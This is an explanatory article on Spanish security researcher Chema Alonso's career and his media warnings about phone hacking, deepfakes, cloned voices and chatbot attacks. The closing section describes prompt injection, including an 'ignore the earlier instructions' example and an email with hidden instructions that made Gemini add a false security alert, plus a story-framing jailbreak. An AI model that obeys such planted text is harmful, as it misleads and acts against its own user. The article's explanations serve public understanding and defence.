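# Chema Alonso's warnings about AI in Spanish media and television

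## Chema Alonso's career and his place in Spanish media

José María "Chema" Alonso Cebrián, born in Madrid in 1975, is a Spanish computer-security researcher and technology executive. He worked for about twelve years at Telefónica, Spain's largest telecommunications company, where he ran a security unit and later sat on the executive committee. Over the same years he explained hacking to general audiences on television, in the press, at conferences and on a blog that he still writes. When Alonso changed jobs in November 2026, *Chema Alonso ficha por Meta* (de Luis, 2026), a short report for the Spanish technology site Xataka, called him the country's most famous ex-hacker. Artificial intelligence is now one of his regular subjects.

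### From Informática 64 to Meta

Alonso grew up in Móstoles, outside Madrid. He studied computer systems engineering at the Polytechnic University of Madrid and took a master's degree and a doctorate in computer security at Rey Juan Carlos University. His first company was Informática 64, a consultancy, and specialists abroad came to know him through one of its tools, FOCA. The program collects the documents an organisation has put online and reads their metadata, such as the author's user name or the software that produced the file. With enough of these details, an outsider can roughly map the organisation's internal network. In 2010 he presented a way to insert extra settings into the line of text a web application uses to log in to its database at Black Hat, a large security conference.

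In June 2013 Telefónica created a cybersecurity unit, ElevenPaths, put Alonso in charge and drew staff from Informática 64. The unit's best-known consumer product was Latch, a phone app that lets users switch off access to their online accounts when they aren't using them, so that a thief with the right password still cannot get in.

He joined Telefónica's executive committee in 2016 as chief data officer and later became chief digital officer. Many of his public statements in those years were about personal data and how to give people control over it. Having a famous hacker on the committee made it awkward when Telefónica became one of the first large firms hit by WannaCry, a worldwide attack in May 2017 that locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom.

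Alonso left Telefónica in March 2025. The website ADSLZone broke the news just before the Mobile World Congress, the industry's annual fair in Barcelona, and Alonso then confirmed it. *Chema Alonso abandona Telefónica* (Lacort, 2025), another Xataka article, described his exit in its headline as the shipwreck of a pirate who had become an admiral. More than a year later, in *De Telefónica a Meta*, Mohorte (2026) described him as the "star hacker" of José María Álvarez-Pallete's long spell as head of the company, and wrote that Telefónica had ended up repudiating him. Both articles appeared in Xataka, so they are weak evidence of what the Spanish press as a whole thinks of him, but they do show that journalists write about Alonso as a public character as well as quoting him as an expert.

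In August 2025 Alonso became a vice president of Cloudflare, responsible for international development. Cloudflare is an American company that speeds up and protects a large share of the world's websites. The appointment caused a row in football because LaLiga, the Spanish professional league, was in open conflict with Cloudflare over pirated match broadcasts, and Alonso had been advising the body that runs Spanish refereeing on artificial intelligence. He gave up the advisory role the same month. De Luis describes his time at Cloudflare as a year and a half marked by the LaLiga dispute, though August 2025 to November 2026 is closer to fifteen months.

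His next employer is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 20 November, the business newspaper Economía Digital reported in *Chema Alonso, el 'antiguo hacker' de Telefónica, se incorpora a Meta* (2026) that he would start on 23 November as a vice president of product management. According to de Luis, he joins a team called Central Products, which designs tools for use across all of Meta's apps and devices, and he reports to the executive Naomi Gleit.

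Alonso was working at Telefónica when he made his best-known television appearance and gave his 2021 demonstration of faked video. He made his 2025 and 2026 statements during a period when he left one large technology company, joined a second and moved to a third. It is fair to ask whether these companies' interests influenced each of his warnings.

### The vocabulary of his warnings

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of examples. A large language model (LLM) is generative AI that has learned from text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

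The other two terms are older and come from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use. An ethical hacker looks for vulnerabilities with permission, so the owner can fix them. Alonso has long objected to the everyday use of "hacker" to mean a criminal, and said so on television as early as 2014.

A security researcher who warns about AI may be warning that people can use it to deceive others, that they can use it to break into systems, or that the AI itself has weaknesses. Someone who cheats a family with a deepfake may not need a software vulnerability, because the trick relies on the family's trust in a familiar face or voice. A chatbot is software, so it can have flaws that an attacker can look for.

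### Where the public meets him

His largest audience has come from television. In 2014 he hacked a phone on *El Hormiguero*, an evening entertainment show on the commercial channel Antena 3. In 2018 he hosted *Risk Alert*, a twelve-part security web series for Flooxer, an online platform of Antena 3's parent company, Atresmedia.

The press uses Alonso as a source and also reports on him. *Wired* covered his plan to hand personal data back to Telefónica's customers in November 2016. In August 2025, *El País* reported on the football dispute that followed his move to Cloudflare. That article was about Alonso himself, and his expertise was not relevant to it.

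Alonso's presence on radio is less well documented than his presence in other media. Cadena SER's local service covered his honorary doctorate from Rey Juan Carlos University in January 2020, but no dated radio interview in which he discusses AI has surfaced. He may well have given some, since live interviews are hard to find later if nobody transcribes them.

In his conference talks, he addresses a narrower audience. In 2017, he and colleagues presented DirtyTooth at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. They had found that a Bluetooth speaker paired with an iPhone could switch from playing music to requesting the owner's contacts, and copy them without the owner noticing. Ethical hackers usually work this way, finding a flaw, showing that it can be exploited and publishing it.

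Alonso's blog, *Un informático en el lado del mal* ("A computer scientist on the side of evil"), is the one outlet where he addresses the public without an editor or presenter. Its description lists cybersecurity, AI, innovation, technology, comics and personal matters. A typical AI post, *LightShed versus NightShade & Glaze* (2025), published that July, covers a contest over copyright. Artists use NightShade and Glaze to alter their pictures almost invisibly, so that image generators learn the wrong things from them, and LightShed is a tool for undoing the alteration. In December 2026 he told readers to abandon RSA, a 1970s encryption method still widely used, in *Despídete de RSA y muévete a la Criptografía Post-AI cuanto antes* (2026). "Post-AI cryptography" plays on "post-quantum cryptography", the established name for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

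Alonso also uses his blog to advertise books on hacking with AI and on attacking AI systems, and to offer readers video meetings with him. This is ordinary for a professional blog, but it means readers see his warnings about AI next to products on the same subject.

### How Spanish media cover AI

Two academic studies describe the kind of coverage in which Alonso's warnings appear, but they do not measure his influence on it. Neither study names him or gives security experts their own category.

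The first, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026), deals with online newspapers. The team collected 2,705 texts containing the abbreviation "IA" (Spanish for AI) from six outlets: *El País*, *El Mundo*, *20 Minutos*, *El Confidencial*, *ElDiario.es* and *Infolibre*. The texts run from December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, to November 2023, and the monthly number rose from 98 to 411 over that year. The team searched them for the word *riesgo* ("risk"), discarded passages unrelated to AI, and kept about 547 statements that made clear who or what was in danger. They then sorted these statements by what was at risk.

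| At risk | Statements | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 152 | 27.7% | Loss of control over very capable systems, autonomous weapons |
| Individuals | 145 | 26.5% | Lost jobs, surveillance, impersonation |
| The economy | 98 | 17.9% | Automation, concentration of power, financial bubbles |
| Social groups | 57 | 10.4% | Biased systems, harm to marginalised communities |
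| Institutions | 47 | 8.6% | Disinformation, cyberattacks |
| Technological systems and infrastructure | 44 | 8.0% | Security flaws, false answers from AI |
| The environment | 5 | 0.9% | Energy use |

Alonso's usual subjects fall into several of these categories. Impersonation counts as a risk to individuals, cyberattacks as a risk to institutions, and security flaws as a risk to technological systems. Risks to institutions and technological systems together make up about a sixth of the statements, and many of those are not about security. On these figures, the practical dangers a hacker would talk about were a modest part of the conversation in 2023 and received much less attention than the fate of humanity.

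The search may have missed some warnings, because a journalist who writes about a cloned voice and a stolen bank transfer may use the words "fraud" or "attack" and never write *riesgo* ("risk"). The published counts also contain an error. For *El Confidencial*, the team lists 111 passages with the word "risk" but 282 with the word in the context of AI, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. That outlet supplied 154 of the 547 statements, more than any other. The broad ranking may still hold after a correction, but the exact percentages call for some caution.

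García-Orosa and colleagues also recorded who voiced the risks. Journalists and media outlets made up 28.6% of the voices, governments and regulators 25.6%, companies 21.5%, and academics and experts 15.9%. Members of the public and non-governmental organisations made up less than 5% each. Alonso was a Telefónica executive throughout the period, so a quotation from him could have been counted under either companies or experts, and the totals don't show how often newspapers quoted people like him. The team does quote an article on AI and cybersecurity that Luis Corrons wrote for *20 Minutos* in February 2023. They use it as an example of playing down the risks, because Corrons points out that security companies use AI too, to block attacks.

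Press attention to AI risk followed events, most of them abroad. Mentions of risk peaked in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, when 42 of the 100 mentions concerned civilisation and humanity. The team suggests that some technology companies may emphasise distant catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms and regulation. Their evidence is that journalists and interviewees voice this suspicion in the articles, which shows that it circulated in the Spanish press but not whether it is correct.

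Spanish television channels' coverage of AI looked less negative than the newspapers'. In *La IA como contenido informativo en las cadenas de televisión españolas*, Díaz Monsalvo and López Vidales (2025) studied the three most-watched news services, those of the public channel La 1 and the commercial channels Antena 3 and Telecinco, from January 2023 to February 2024. Only 256 of the 798 items were broadcast in news programmes. The other 542, half of them Telecinco's, were articles on the channels' websites, though they are often taken for television reports. The paper gives the number of quoted sources as 1,542 in its summary and 1,524 in its results, a difference too small to affect the proportions. About 33% of the items presented AI positively, 25% negatively and 29% both ways, while 13% were neutral. The newspaper study looked only at statements of risk, so it could not have found positive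 coverage, and the two results do not conflict.

Businesspeople were the most frequent source, with 234 appearances, ahead of engineers with 167. Security experts are in the same category as police officers, judges, prosecutors and lawyers, and the paper's definition covers only those whose work touches on privacy and data protection. This group appeared 44 times in the broadcast reports, including 28 times in purely negative reports and 5 times in purely positive ones. Doctors appeared 17 times, including 12 times in positive reports and once in a negative one. Díaz Monsalvo and López Vidales attribute the legal and security group's mostly negative coverage to the misuse of AI, which leads reporters to seek people who can discuss its legal consequences. If the explanation holds for the security experts in the group, television reporters mostly call on them for warnings after something has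 gone wrong.

It also gives them little time. The 256 reports total under six and a half hours, or about ninety seconds each, and a typical report contained two or three short statements from different people. Longer coverage was rare and sometimes followed a scandal. On 19 and 20 September 2023, Antena 3 broadcast two interviews of more than five minutes each, after a case in the region of Extremadura in which more than twenty minors were victims of AI-generated fake nudes. That November, Telecinco ran a two-minute report on what deepfake victims can do.

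A guest on the entertainment programme *El Hormiguero* can spend several minutes on one demonstration while the presenter reacts, which isn't possible in a ninety-second news report. The television study covers only news programmes, so it excludes the show, as well as Alonso's talks and blog.

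## The phone hack on El Hormiguero and his advice on privacy

In 2014 Alonso hacked the mobile phone of Pablo Motos, the presenter of *El Hormiguero*, on camera. The clip had 12 million views, according to a 2024 listing. That figure counts plays, not individual viewers, and excludes the original broadcast audience, but probably few other explanations of computer security in Spanish have reached as many people.

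The exact date is less certain than the year. Antena 3's page for his interview on the programme is dated 18 February 2014, but its web address contains the date 8 September 2014, which may only be when the channel moved or refiled the page. The interview more likely took place in February, and the hack probably did too, although he may have visited the studio more than once that year.

There is little record of how Alonso got into the phone or what he told Motos to do about it. In general, an intruder relies on a lapse by the phone's owner, such as choosing a code that is easy to guess, putting off a security update, joining a wireless network that somebody else controls, or accepting a request without reading it. Most people have recently done at least one of these things, and viewers had no reason to think Motos was more careless than they were, so his phone was a good example.

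### Hackers and cybercriminals

On the same programme, Alonso asked people to distinguish hackers from cybercriminals, and Antena 3 used the remark as the title of its clip. He explained the difference at more length to former students of ESADE, a Spanish business school. According to ESADE Alumni's *A cold war has been taking place on the internet*, he described a hacker as someone who loves technology and wants to push it beyond what it was made for. Cybercriminals, he said, do not care whether the technology they use is innovative. The report dates the talk to Thursday 21 October but gives no year. That date fell on a Thursday in both 2010 and 2021, and 2021 is more likely because he was better known by then.

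He also told the alumni that most hackers are highly educated and usually have a PhD. Alonso has one himself, but this is hard to believe of hackers in general, since many well-known ones taught themselves.

His definition depends on curiosity and good intentions, whereas the usual definition of an ethical hacker depends on permission. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network only out of curiosity might meet Alonso's definition, but Spanish law punishes unauthorised access whatever the motive. Some hackers also move from crime to legitimate work. The American hacker Kevin Mitnick, who later helped to popularise one of Alonso's demonstrations, served about five years in prison for computer crimes before he became a security consultant.

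Alonso also campaigned from 2014 for the Royal Spanish Academy to change its definition of "hacker", according to *A computer against the language* (2018), a translated article. The Academy's dictionary, the standard authority on Spanish, used to define a hacker only as a computer pirate. The Academy eventually added a second sense, an expert in computers who works on the security of systems, but kept the first. This was reasonable, because Spanish speakers use the word both ways.

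Alonso had practical reasons to care about the distinction between hackers and criminals. He ran a company unit staffed by people who break into systems for a living, and clients have to trust them. The distinction also makes a televised hack acceptable, because if "hacker" only meant "criminal", Motos would have been inviting a guest to commit an offence on a family entertainment show.

### Cameras, passwords and personal data

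Some of Alonso's advice predates the broadcast. In 2013, the year Telefónica set up ElevenPaths, he told a trade magazine that he put tape over the webcam of any computer he worked on. He said people would be surprised by how easy a webcam is to hack. Capacity Media's *Chema Alonso, Eleven Paths* describes one method, in which an attacker hides code behind the "play" button on a web page, and a visitor who clicks to watch a video gives the attacker access to the camera instead. When the interviewer joked that this was enough to make anyone paranoid, Alonso replied that all hackers are paranoid and have to be.

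That trick is dated, because browsers now ask separately before a page can use the camera. Since a laptop camera points at the user's face, blackmail with intimate images is a more obvious danger than the one Capacity Media reported, a thief filming someone's keyboard to learn their passwords. Taping over the camera is still good advice because it works however the camera is switched on, including by methods nobody has discovered yet. Tape costs almost nothing and can be checked at a glance, but it doesn't stop the microphone from recording.

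Alonso's clearest public position on passwords was a product, the ElevenPaths app Latch, which *The Guardian* wrote about on 26 February 2014, eight days after the date on Antena 3's page. Latch is built on the assumption that somebody will eventually steal the password, as is two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. With two-factor authentication, the user confirms each login, usually with a code or a tap, and a convincing impostor can talk people into handing over the code. Latch keeps the account shut until its owner opens it, which is safer, but people have to remember one more thing every time they want to read their email. Alonso's advice was sound, even though he was recommending a habit that his own unit had built a business on.

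Neither measure would have stopped RansomCloud, a later demonstration of his from 2017 and 2018, in which a malicious app asks for access to a person's online mailbox through the same kind of window that legitimate apps use. If the person agrees, the app encrypts the mail so that its owner can no longer read it. The attacker never needs the password, and a second factor doesn't help, because the real owner has logged in and given permission. People can protect themselves by reading what an app asks for before accepting, but that habit is harder to teach than using a strip of tape. DirtyTooth, his 2017 demonstration with a Bluetooth speaker, exposed a related problem. People think they are only letting a speaker play music when they pair it, but they may also be giving it access to their contacts.

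By November 2016, when *Wired* covered his plan to give Telefónica's customers control of their data, Alonso was also talking about what companies know about people. This is a different privacy problem from theft, because a phone company already has records of whom its customers call and roughly where they are. Tape and good passwords don't protect people from a company that collected the information lawfully, so customers depend on the company to show them what it holds and to respect their choices. Alonso was right to raise the subject, but he was the executive in charge of data at one of the companies concerned, and customers who accepted the offer would still have had to trust Telefónica.

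He also gave his advice on other programmes, in an interview on *Salvados*, Jordi Évole's current affairs programme on laSexta, and as host of the twelve episodes of *Risk Alert* in 2018. *Chema Alonso answers us exclusively for LxA*, an undated interview on the site Linux Adictos, opens with what the interviewer calls the obligatory question, which mentions Motos, Évole and another laSexta presenter, Mamen Mendizábal. All three worked for channels owned by Atresmedia, which also ran the platform that carried *Risk Alert*, so Alonso reached much of his television audience through one media group.

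No dated statement by Alonso on teaching digital skills to children has surfaced. *Risk Alert* is the closest thing to a course for adults. A series has an advantage over a single stunt because it can return to a subject and deal with one habit at a time.

### Who warns about AI on the programme

No record has been found of Alonso appearing on *El Hormiguero* after 2014, or of him ever presenting a segment on AI there. By 2026, other people were presenting the programme's AI segments.

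On 23 June 2026 a guest called Suko came on the show to give advice about AI, the same night as the influencer RoRo. *Suko nos advierte de los peligros de la IA* (Jiménez, 2026) quotes the main message, that we have to doubt everything and check every kind of information. Nobody can follow this advice, though it is an understandable reaction to convincing fakes. Anyone who tried to verify everything would get through very little of the day's news, and doubting everything without checking would lead people to disbelieve true reports along with false ones. Viewers need to know which messages deserve a check, such as urgent requests for money.

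The programme returned in September for its twenty-first season. Bea (2026) reported in *El Hormiguero arrasa en su inicio de temporada*, on the channel's own website, that the opening led its time slot with 17.9% of the television audience. The channel presented one of the new faces, 21-year-old Anas Andaloussi, as one of Spain's leading experts in AI, but it was promoting its own contributor, so the description is weak evidence of his expertise.

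His subjects that autumn were much larger than a presenter's phone:

| Date (2026) | How Antena 3 presented Andaloussi's segment |
|---|---|
| 15 September | An "alarming" warning, under the question of whether AI could end humanity |
| 14 October | AI can replicate itself |
| 26 October | Leading AI companies have issued a "maximum alert" |
| 24 November | How to protect yourself from cyberattacks that use AI |

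The first of these comes from Antena 3's *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial acabar con la humanidad?* (2026). Its headline is a question and doesn't show how Andaloussi answered it. In October, *Se ralentiza, pero no para* (Fernández Ferreira, 2026) reported that Andaloussi had passed on news from one of the leading AI companies. Self-replication means that a system copies itself to another computer and runs there. How worrying that is depends on whether it happened in a test of that ability or on machines the system had not been given access to, and a headline is too short to explain the difference. Twelve days later, *Empresas líderes en IA emiten una "alerta máxima"*, also by Fernández Ferreira, reported the "maximum alert". Between the two, the channel ran a profile, *Quién es Anas Andaloussi, el nuevo colaborador de El Hormiguero* (2026), that introduced him as the programme's AI expert.

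The November segment came closest to Alonso's subject of twelve years earlier. Andaloussi warned about cyberattacks that use AI and explained how to prevent them, according to Antena 3's *¿Cómo protegerte de los ciberataques?* (2026). Many attacks hit companies rather than individuals, which limits what advice to viewers can achieve. Viewers can update their own phones, but if a shop's website is hacked and loses their data, they can only limit the damage, mainly by using a different password for every account and turning on two-factor authentication.

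### Live hacking as a way to teach

Alonso's method has clear advantages. Most people have heard that phones are insecure but have done nothing about it, because they can't picture an attack happening to a particular person at a particular time. Watching a stranger get into a familiar presenter's phone gives them an example. They can follow it without technical vocabulary, and they see the result for themselves, so they don't have to take an expert's word for it. A demonstration can also reach people who would never choose to read about security, since they tuned in for the celebrity guest.

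But a successful hack in a studio shows only that an attack is possible, not how often it happens. The guest has time to prepare, picks a method that works and can easily get near the phone. A criminal on the other side of the world has none of these advantages and will usually prefer to send the same deceptive message to a hundred thousand people. Viewers may come away afraid that an expert will target them personally, when they are more likely to lose an account because they reused a password.

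Safety also conflicts with explanation. A responsible presenter leaves out the steps of the hack so that viewers can't copy it, but those steps connect the break-in to something the owner did. Without them, the audience may conclude that hackers can get into anything, and someone who believes that has no reason to choose a better password. The presenter can avoid this by naming the careless habit while hiding the technique, and then showing the same attack fail once the owner has corrected the habit, although the failed attack makes duller television.

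It is unknown whether the 2014 segment changed anyone's behaviour. Finding out would have required surveying viewers about their habits before the broadcast and again some months later. Alonso's strip of tape is more useful as advice than his most famous stunt, because anyone who hears about it knows what to do.

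## His warnings about deepfakes and cloned voices

Alonso gave his main warning about deepfakes in a 2021 talk at OpenExpo Virtual Experience, an online conference on open-source software. He described faked video as a growing problem for computer security and showed a Chrome plug-in that he and his team had developed to detect it.

Two articles on technology sites covered the talk, HWLibre's *OpenEXPO Virtual Experience* and Linux Adictos' *OpenEXPO*, but they overlap so closely that they amount to little more than one account. Both report about 15,000 deepfake videos in 2019 and almost 50,000 in 2020, 96% of them pornographic. Neither gives a source, but the numbers match counts by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that searched the web for deepfakes and later renamed itself Sensity. It found 14,678 videos in 2019 and 49,081 by June 2020. The 96% comes from the 2019 count, although both articles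 apply it to the larger total.

Deeptrace counted the videos it could find online, not victims, viewings or frauds, so its totals excluded faked phone calls. Only about 590 of the videos in its 2019 count were not pornographic, and the pornographic ones targeted women. Linux Adictos nevertheless dwells on hoaxes against political leaders, and reports Alonso's view that deepfakes could contribute to a rise in cyberattacks. The count was good evidence of sexual abuse but did little to show a danger from political hoaxes or cyberattacks.

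Political fakes did become more common, from a low base. *Deepfakes y fact-checking* (García-Marín, Noain-Sánchez and Salvat-Martinrey, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 Spanish fact-checkers and 5 academics in the first half of 2025. One fact-checker, citing the European Digital Media Observatory, said that AI-made hoaxes accounted for roughly 5 to 10% of the claims fact-checkers examined, up from 1% or less a few years earlier. They added that spreading a real video out of context can be cheaper than making a fake one. Another had seen a clear increase in crude edits that slightly alter the lip movements and add a cloned voice. Alonso was right about the trend, but his plug-in examined faces, and much of the deception in these edits comes from the voice.

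### How the plug-in judged a video

The user chose a video in the browser and ran the tests on it. Detectors of this kind usually split a video into still frames, then find and cut out the face in each one. A neural network trained on real and fake examples scores each face, and the program combines the scores into a verdict on the whole video. HWLibre and Linux Adictos list four pieces of research behind the plug-in but don't explain how it combined their results, so it is unclear what a user saw when the tests disagreed.

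FaceForensics++ is a large collection of manipulated videos, made by applying several face-swapping and expression-changing methods to 1,000 real clips. A network trained on it learns to tell real faces from altered ones without anyone specifying which traces to look for. According to HWLibre, Alonso's team also used its own database in training to improve the results.

The second project looks for flaws left by fitting a generated face onto the head in the original video. *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* explains that the deepfake programs of the time could only generate faces at a limited resolution, then had to stretch and rotate them to fit. This left the face slightly blurrier than the skin and hair around it, or different in texture. The researchers could train their network without deepfakes, because blurring and warping real faces produces much the same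 flaw.

*Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* describes a way to detect face swaps by comparing two estimates of which way the head is pointing, one from the middle of the face and one from the whole face. The estimates should nearly agree in a real video, but they can differ by several degrees in a fake because a face swap replaces the middle of the face and leaves the outline of the head alone. The plug-in used HopeNet, a network that estimates the angle of a head from a picture, to find such differences.

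The last paper, *CNN-generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now*, concerns entire images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes a picture by passing small filters across it, and many image generators of the period used CNNs to build a large picture from a small one. This left faint, regular patterns in the pixels. The researchers trained a detector on pictures from a single generator and found that it could also detect pictures from generators not included in its training.

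Alonso told the conference that defenders had to both analyse images forensically and extract biological data. Forensic analysis looks for marks left by editing, such as a blurred edge or a repeating pattern. Biological methods check whether the person on screen behaves like a living body. Skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat, and software can measure this even though viewers can't see it. People also blink at fairly regular intervals, which early deepfakes often got wrong. All four projects behind the plug-in look mainly for editing marks or errors of geometry, and none measures a pulse. As the two sites describe it, the plug-in therefore covered forensic analysis much better than biological data.

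### How well detectors work now

The plug-in is now of historical interest because each of its tests relied on a side effect of how people made fakes between about 2018 and 2020, and generators have since changed. *Revisiting Generalizability in Deepfake Detection* (2023) points out that newer programs can draw the whole image from scratch, which leaves no pasted face and so no mismatch between the inside and outside of the face for a detector to find. The paper also reports that leading methods coped with unfamiliar fakes only when they ignored some kinds of trace entirely, although one would expect looking for many kinds to help.

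Detection based on biological signals can also fail. Science Focus reported on a study in *Frontiers in Imaging* which found that deepfakes now show a pulse. Most deepfakes start from real footage of a person, whose pulse can survive the manipulation. A detector that only checks for a pulse will then accept the fake as real.

Social networks compress the videos that users upload, which makes fakes harder to detect because compression discards the fine detail in which many traces lie. FaceForensics++ reported in 2019 that the best detector it tested judged about 99% of uncompressed images correctly, but only 81% after heavy compression. The test was fairly easy, because the detector had trained on fakes made with the same methods.

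In March 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a harder test built from fakes and genuine material that circulated online in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. They scored freely available detectors on how well they ranked fakes above genuine items. Compared with older test collections, scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score does no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

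People can't close this gap by looking more carefully. In June 2026, *El mayor experto del mundo en identificar deepfakes tiene un gran problema* (Pastor, 2026) reported that the forensic specialist Hany Farid could no longer identify deepfakes. ElHuffPost's *El mayor experto del mundo en detectar falsificaciones* (2026) describes this as Farid no longer trusting his own eyes. This claim is narrower than Pastor's Xataka headline, because a forensic specialist can also use software and investigate where a file came from.

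Even a fairly good detector could mislead an ordinary user. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, and 10 of every 1,000 videos a user checks are fake. It will catch 9 of the fakes and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 real videos, so only about one in twelve alarms will be correct. Newsrooms and banks can pass an alarm to a specialist, but most people at home can't.

Alonso kept working on detection after 2021. TelcoTitans' *Telefónica hits R&D accelerator with TU expansion* covers his presentation of TU, a family of Telefónica digital services, at the company's Innovation Day in 2024, and lists AI-generated content detection among the subjects. According to Telefónica's *TU VerifAI, detection of AI-generated or manipulated content*, the TU detector checks images, video and audio. The 2021 plug-in apparently did not check audio. Telefónica's *TU VerifAI*, an invitation to a user test, valued ten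 analyses at €45. At €4.50 each, people would probably save them for something that already worried them. Alonso was also promoting his employer's product, so there is reason to want independent accuracy figures before relying on it.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of it. A typical system learns how voices differ by training on many speakers. It reduces a short recording to a set of numbers that describe the voice, then generates whatever words the user types in that voice. Because the training already covers general patterns of speech, the system needs very little audio from the person being copied. In *Cuando un desconocido tiene la voz de quien más quieres*, Gómez García (2026), a professor of signal theory at the University of Granada, says that a few seconds are enough and that the ear cannot tell the copy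 from the original.

Television presenters are easy targets because anyone can find hours of clean recordings of them, and viewers feel they know them. In June 2025 the Antena 3 presenter Manu Sánchez complained that somebody had cloned his voice to promote a fraud, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Used to Defraud by Cloning Spanish TV Presenter's Identity* (2025).

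A detector has little to work with on a telephone call because there is no face and the line removes part of the sound. The victim also has to decide within a minute or two, so a useful detector would have to run during the call. In *¿Se puede cazar un audio deepfake antes de que termine de hablar?*, Molina López, Patricio and colleagues (2026) address this problem for recorded voice messages and other fake audio. Telefónica has patented a system meant to recognise synthetic voices in real time, which Gómez Guerrero describes in *Protecting voice communications privacy and security from synthetic voice threats*. However, a patent does not show how often the system is right on an ordinary phone line.

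Official advice therefore focuses on verifying who is calling. In *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, tells people to contact the relative or friend on a number they already know. It also suggests that families agree on a secret phrase to ask for when a familiar voice makes an urgent request for money. Both measures work however good the clone is, as long as the family keeps the phrase off the internet and remembers to ask for it. Telefónica's *Clonación de voz con inteligencia artificial* (2026) also covers suspicious calls, but the company published it twenty months after Alonso left, so it is not evidence of what he recommends.

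### The call in León

According to apd.cat's *An AI vishing scam impersonated Pablo Motos* (2026), a woman in León, in north-western Spain, answered a call in spring 2026 from what sounded like Motos, the presenter whose phone Alonso had hacked on television. The callers said she had won the gift card from *El Hormiguero*. When she mentioned the card in reply, they played recorded applause, as if she were live on the programme, and then asked for her personal data, supposedly to deliver the prize.

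Her husband remembered that the programme was not going out from the studio that day. She rang 017, the helpline of Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE). Staff told her this was vishing, a scam in which the caller tries to extract information by phone. They advised her to block the number, report the attempt to the police and watch for her data appearing on websites, and said she could also complain to the Spanish Data Protection Agency. The article calls her a victim but reports no financial loss.

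It also offers no evidence that the callers used AI. A cloned voice is plausible, but a good impressionist could have made the call, and the callers could have taken some of Motos's lines from a broadcast. If the voice was synthetic, a detector already running on her phone could have stopped the fraud at the first sentence, but it would probably have missed an impressionist or a genuine recording. Alonso's 2021 plug-in would not have helped, because it examined video in a browser, and a service that analyses files would have needed a recording of the call.

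Calling back would have stopped the fraud one step later, after she heard about the prize but before she gave anything away. She probably didn't have Motos's number, so the EBA's advice about relatives needs adapting. She would have had to hang up, find the number of the channel or the production company herself, and ask whether the prize existed. Calling the number on her screen would not have been safe, because it might have led back to the callers. A family phrase wouldn't have helped either, because a stranger from television would have no reason to know it.

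Refusing to hand over data would have worked at the last step, and it is the most dependable of these defences because she would not have had to decide whether the voice was real. A genuine winner has to give an address at some point, so the practical rule is to give no details during a call someone else started and to supply them later through the programme's official channels. The broadcast schedule aroused suspicion, not the sound of the voice.

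Alonso has publicly backed only detection among these defences, in the 2021 talk and again with Telefónica's services in 2024. No later statement by him on what people should do about a cloned voice has surfaced, so the advice to call back or to withhold data can't be attributed to him. Both would fit the thinking behind his app Latch, since a stranger may now be able to use a familiar voice, just as they might use someone else's password.

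## His warnings about chatbots and AI-assisted hacking

Alonso has recently warned that people can manipulate an LLM into doing something its user or maker doesn't want, and that they can use AI to break into other systems. His material on manipulating LLMs is mostly for security professionals, while his remarks about AI-assisted break-ins have reached the general press.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

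A prompt is the instruction or text that a user gives an AI model. Prompt injection means placing text in something an LLM reads so that the model follows an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Hacking*, a page from an online course, reproduces a harmless example that Riley Goodside published in 2022. The user asks GPT-3, an early LLM, to translate an English text into French. The text is an order to ignore the earlier instructions and reply with a silly boast, and GPT-3 obeys it.

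The trick works because the model receives the request and the text to translate as a single sequence of words. It has learned to distinguish instructions from the text it should work on using only wording and context, and nothing in the software enforces that distinction.

Websites had a similar problem long before chatbots. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and a badly written site runs the command. A 1998 paper on SQL injection started Alonso's career, according to *From SQL Injection to Cloudflare VP*, a March 2026 interview on Cloudflare TV, his then employer's channel. The attack on database logins that he presented in 2010 is a related technique. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. LLMs have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, and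 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

Email gives a more realistic idea of the harm. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes how a researcher hid instructions in an email that made Google's Gemini add a false security alert to its summary. The recipient wouldn't have seen the instructions, and an alert in Google's own summary is more convincing than one from a stranger. An assistant that can only summarise can still mislead its user, but if it can also send messages or make payments, an outsider may be able to make it do so. People can limit the risk by connecting an assistant only to the accounts it needs and making it ask before it sends or buys anything.

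A jailbreak is a request worded so that an LLM produces what its makers trained it to refuse. Suppose a museum trains its chatbot not to give away the answers to a children's quiz. A visitor who asks for a story in which a guide reads the answers aloud may get them anyway. The user breaks the rules in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Ordinary users can't do much about jailbreaks, which are for the LLM's makers to address.

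No explanation of either technique by Alonso for non-specialists has been found. On his blog, he advertises a book called *Hacking IA*, which covers both techniques as well as hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact. The book is for people who want to test AI systems, so non-specialists are unlikely to read it.

Alonso has a good example of a hallucination for a general audience. SecuritySenses' *AI Agents Now Rank With the Top 3 Hacking Teams*, a repost of the description of the March interview, mentions that Gemini invented a spell in jail for him. The model may have produced the detail by association, because plenty of writing about famous hackers involves prison, but that is a guess. The error didn't require an attack on Gemini. The example also gives people a reason to check a chatbot's claims about a person elsewhere before repeating them.

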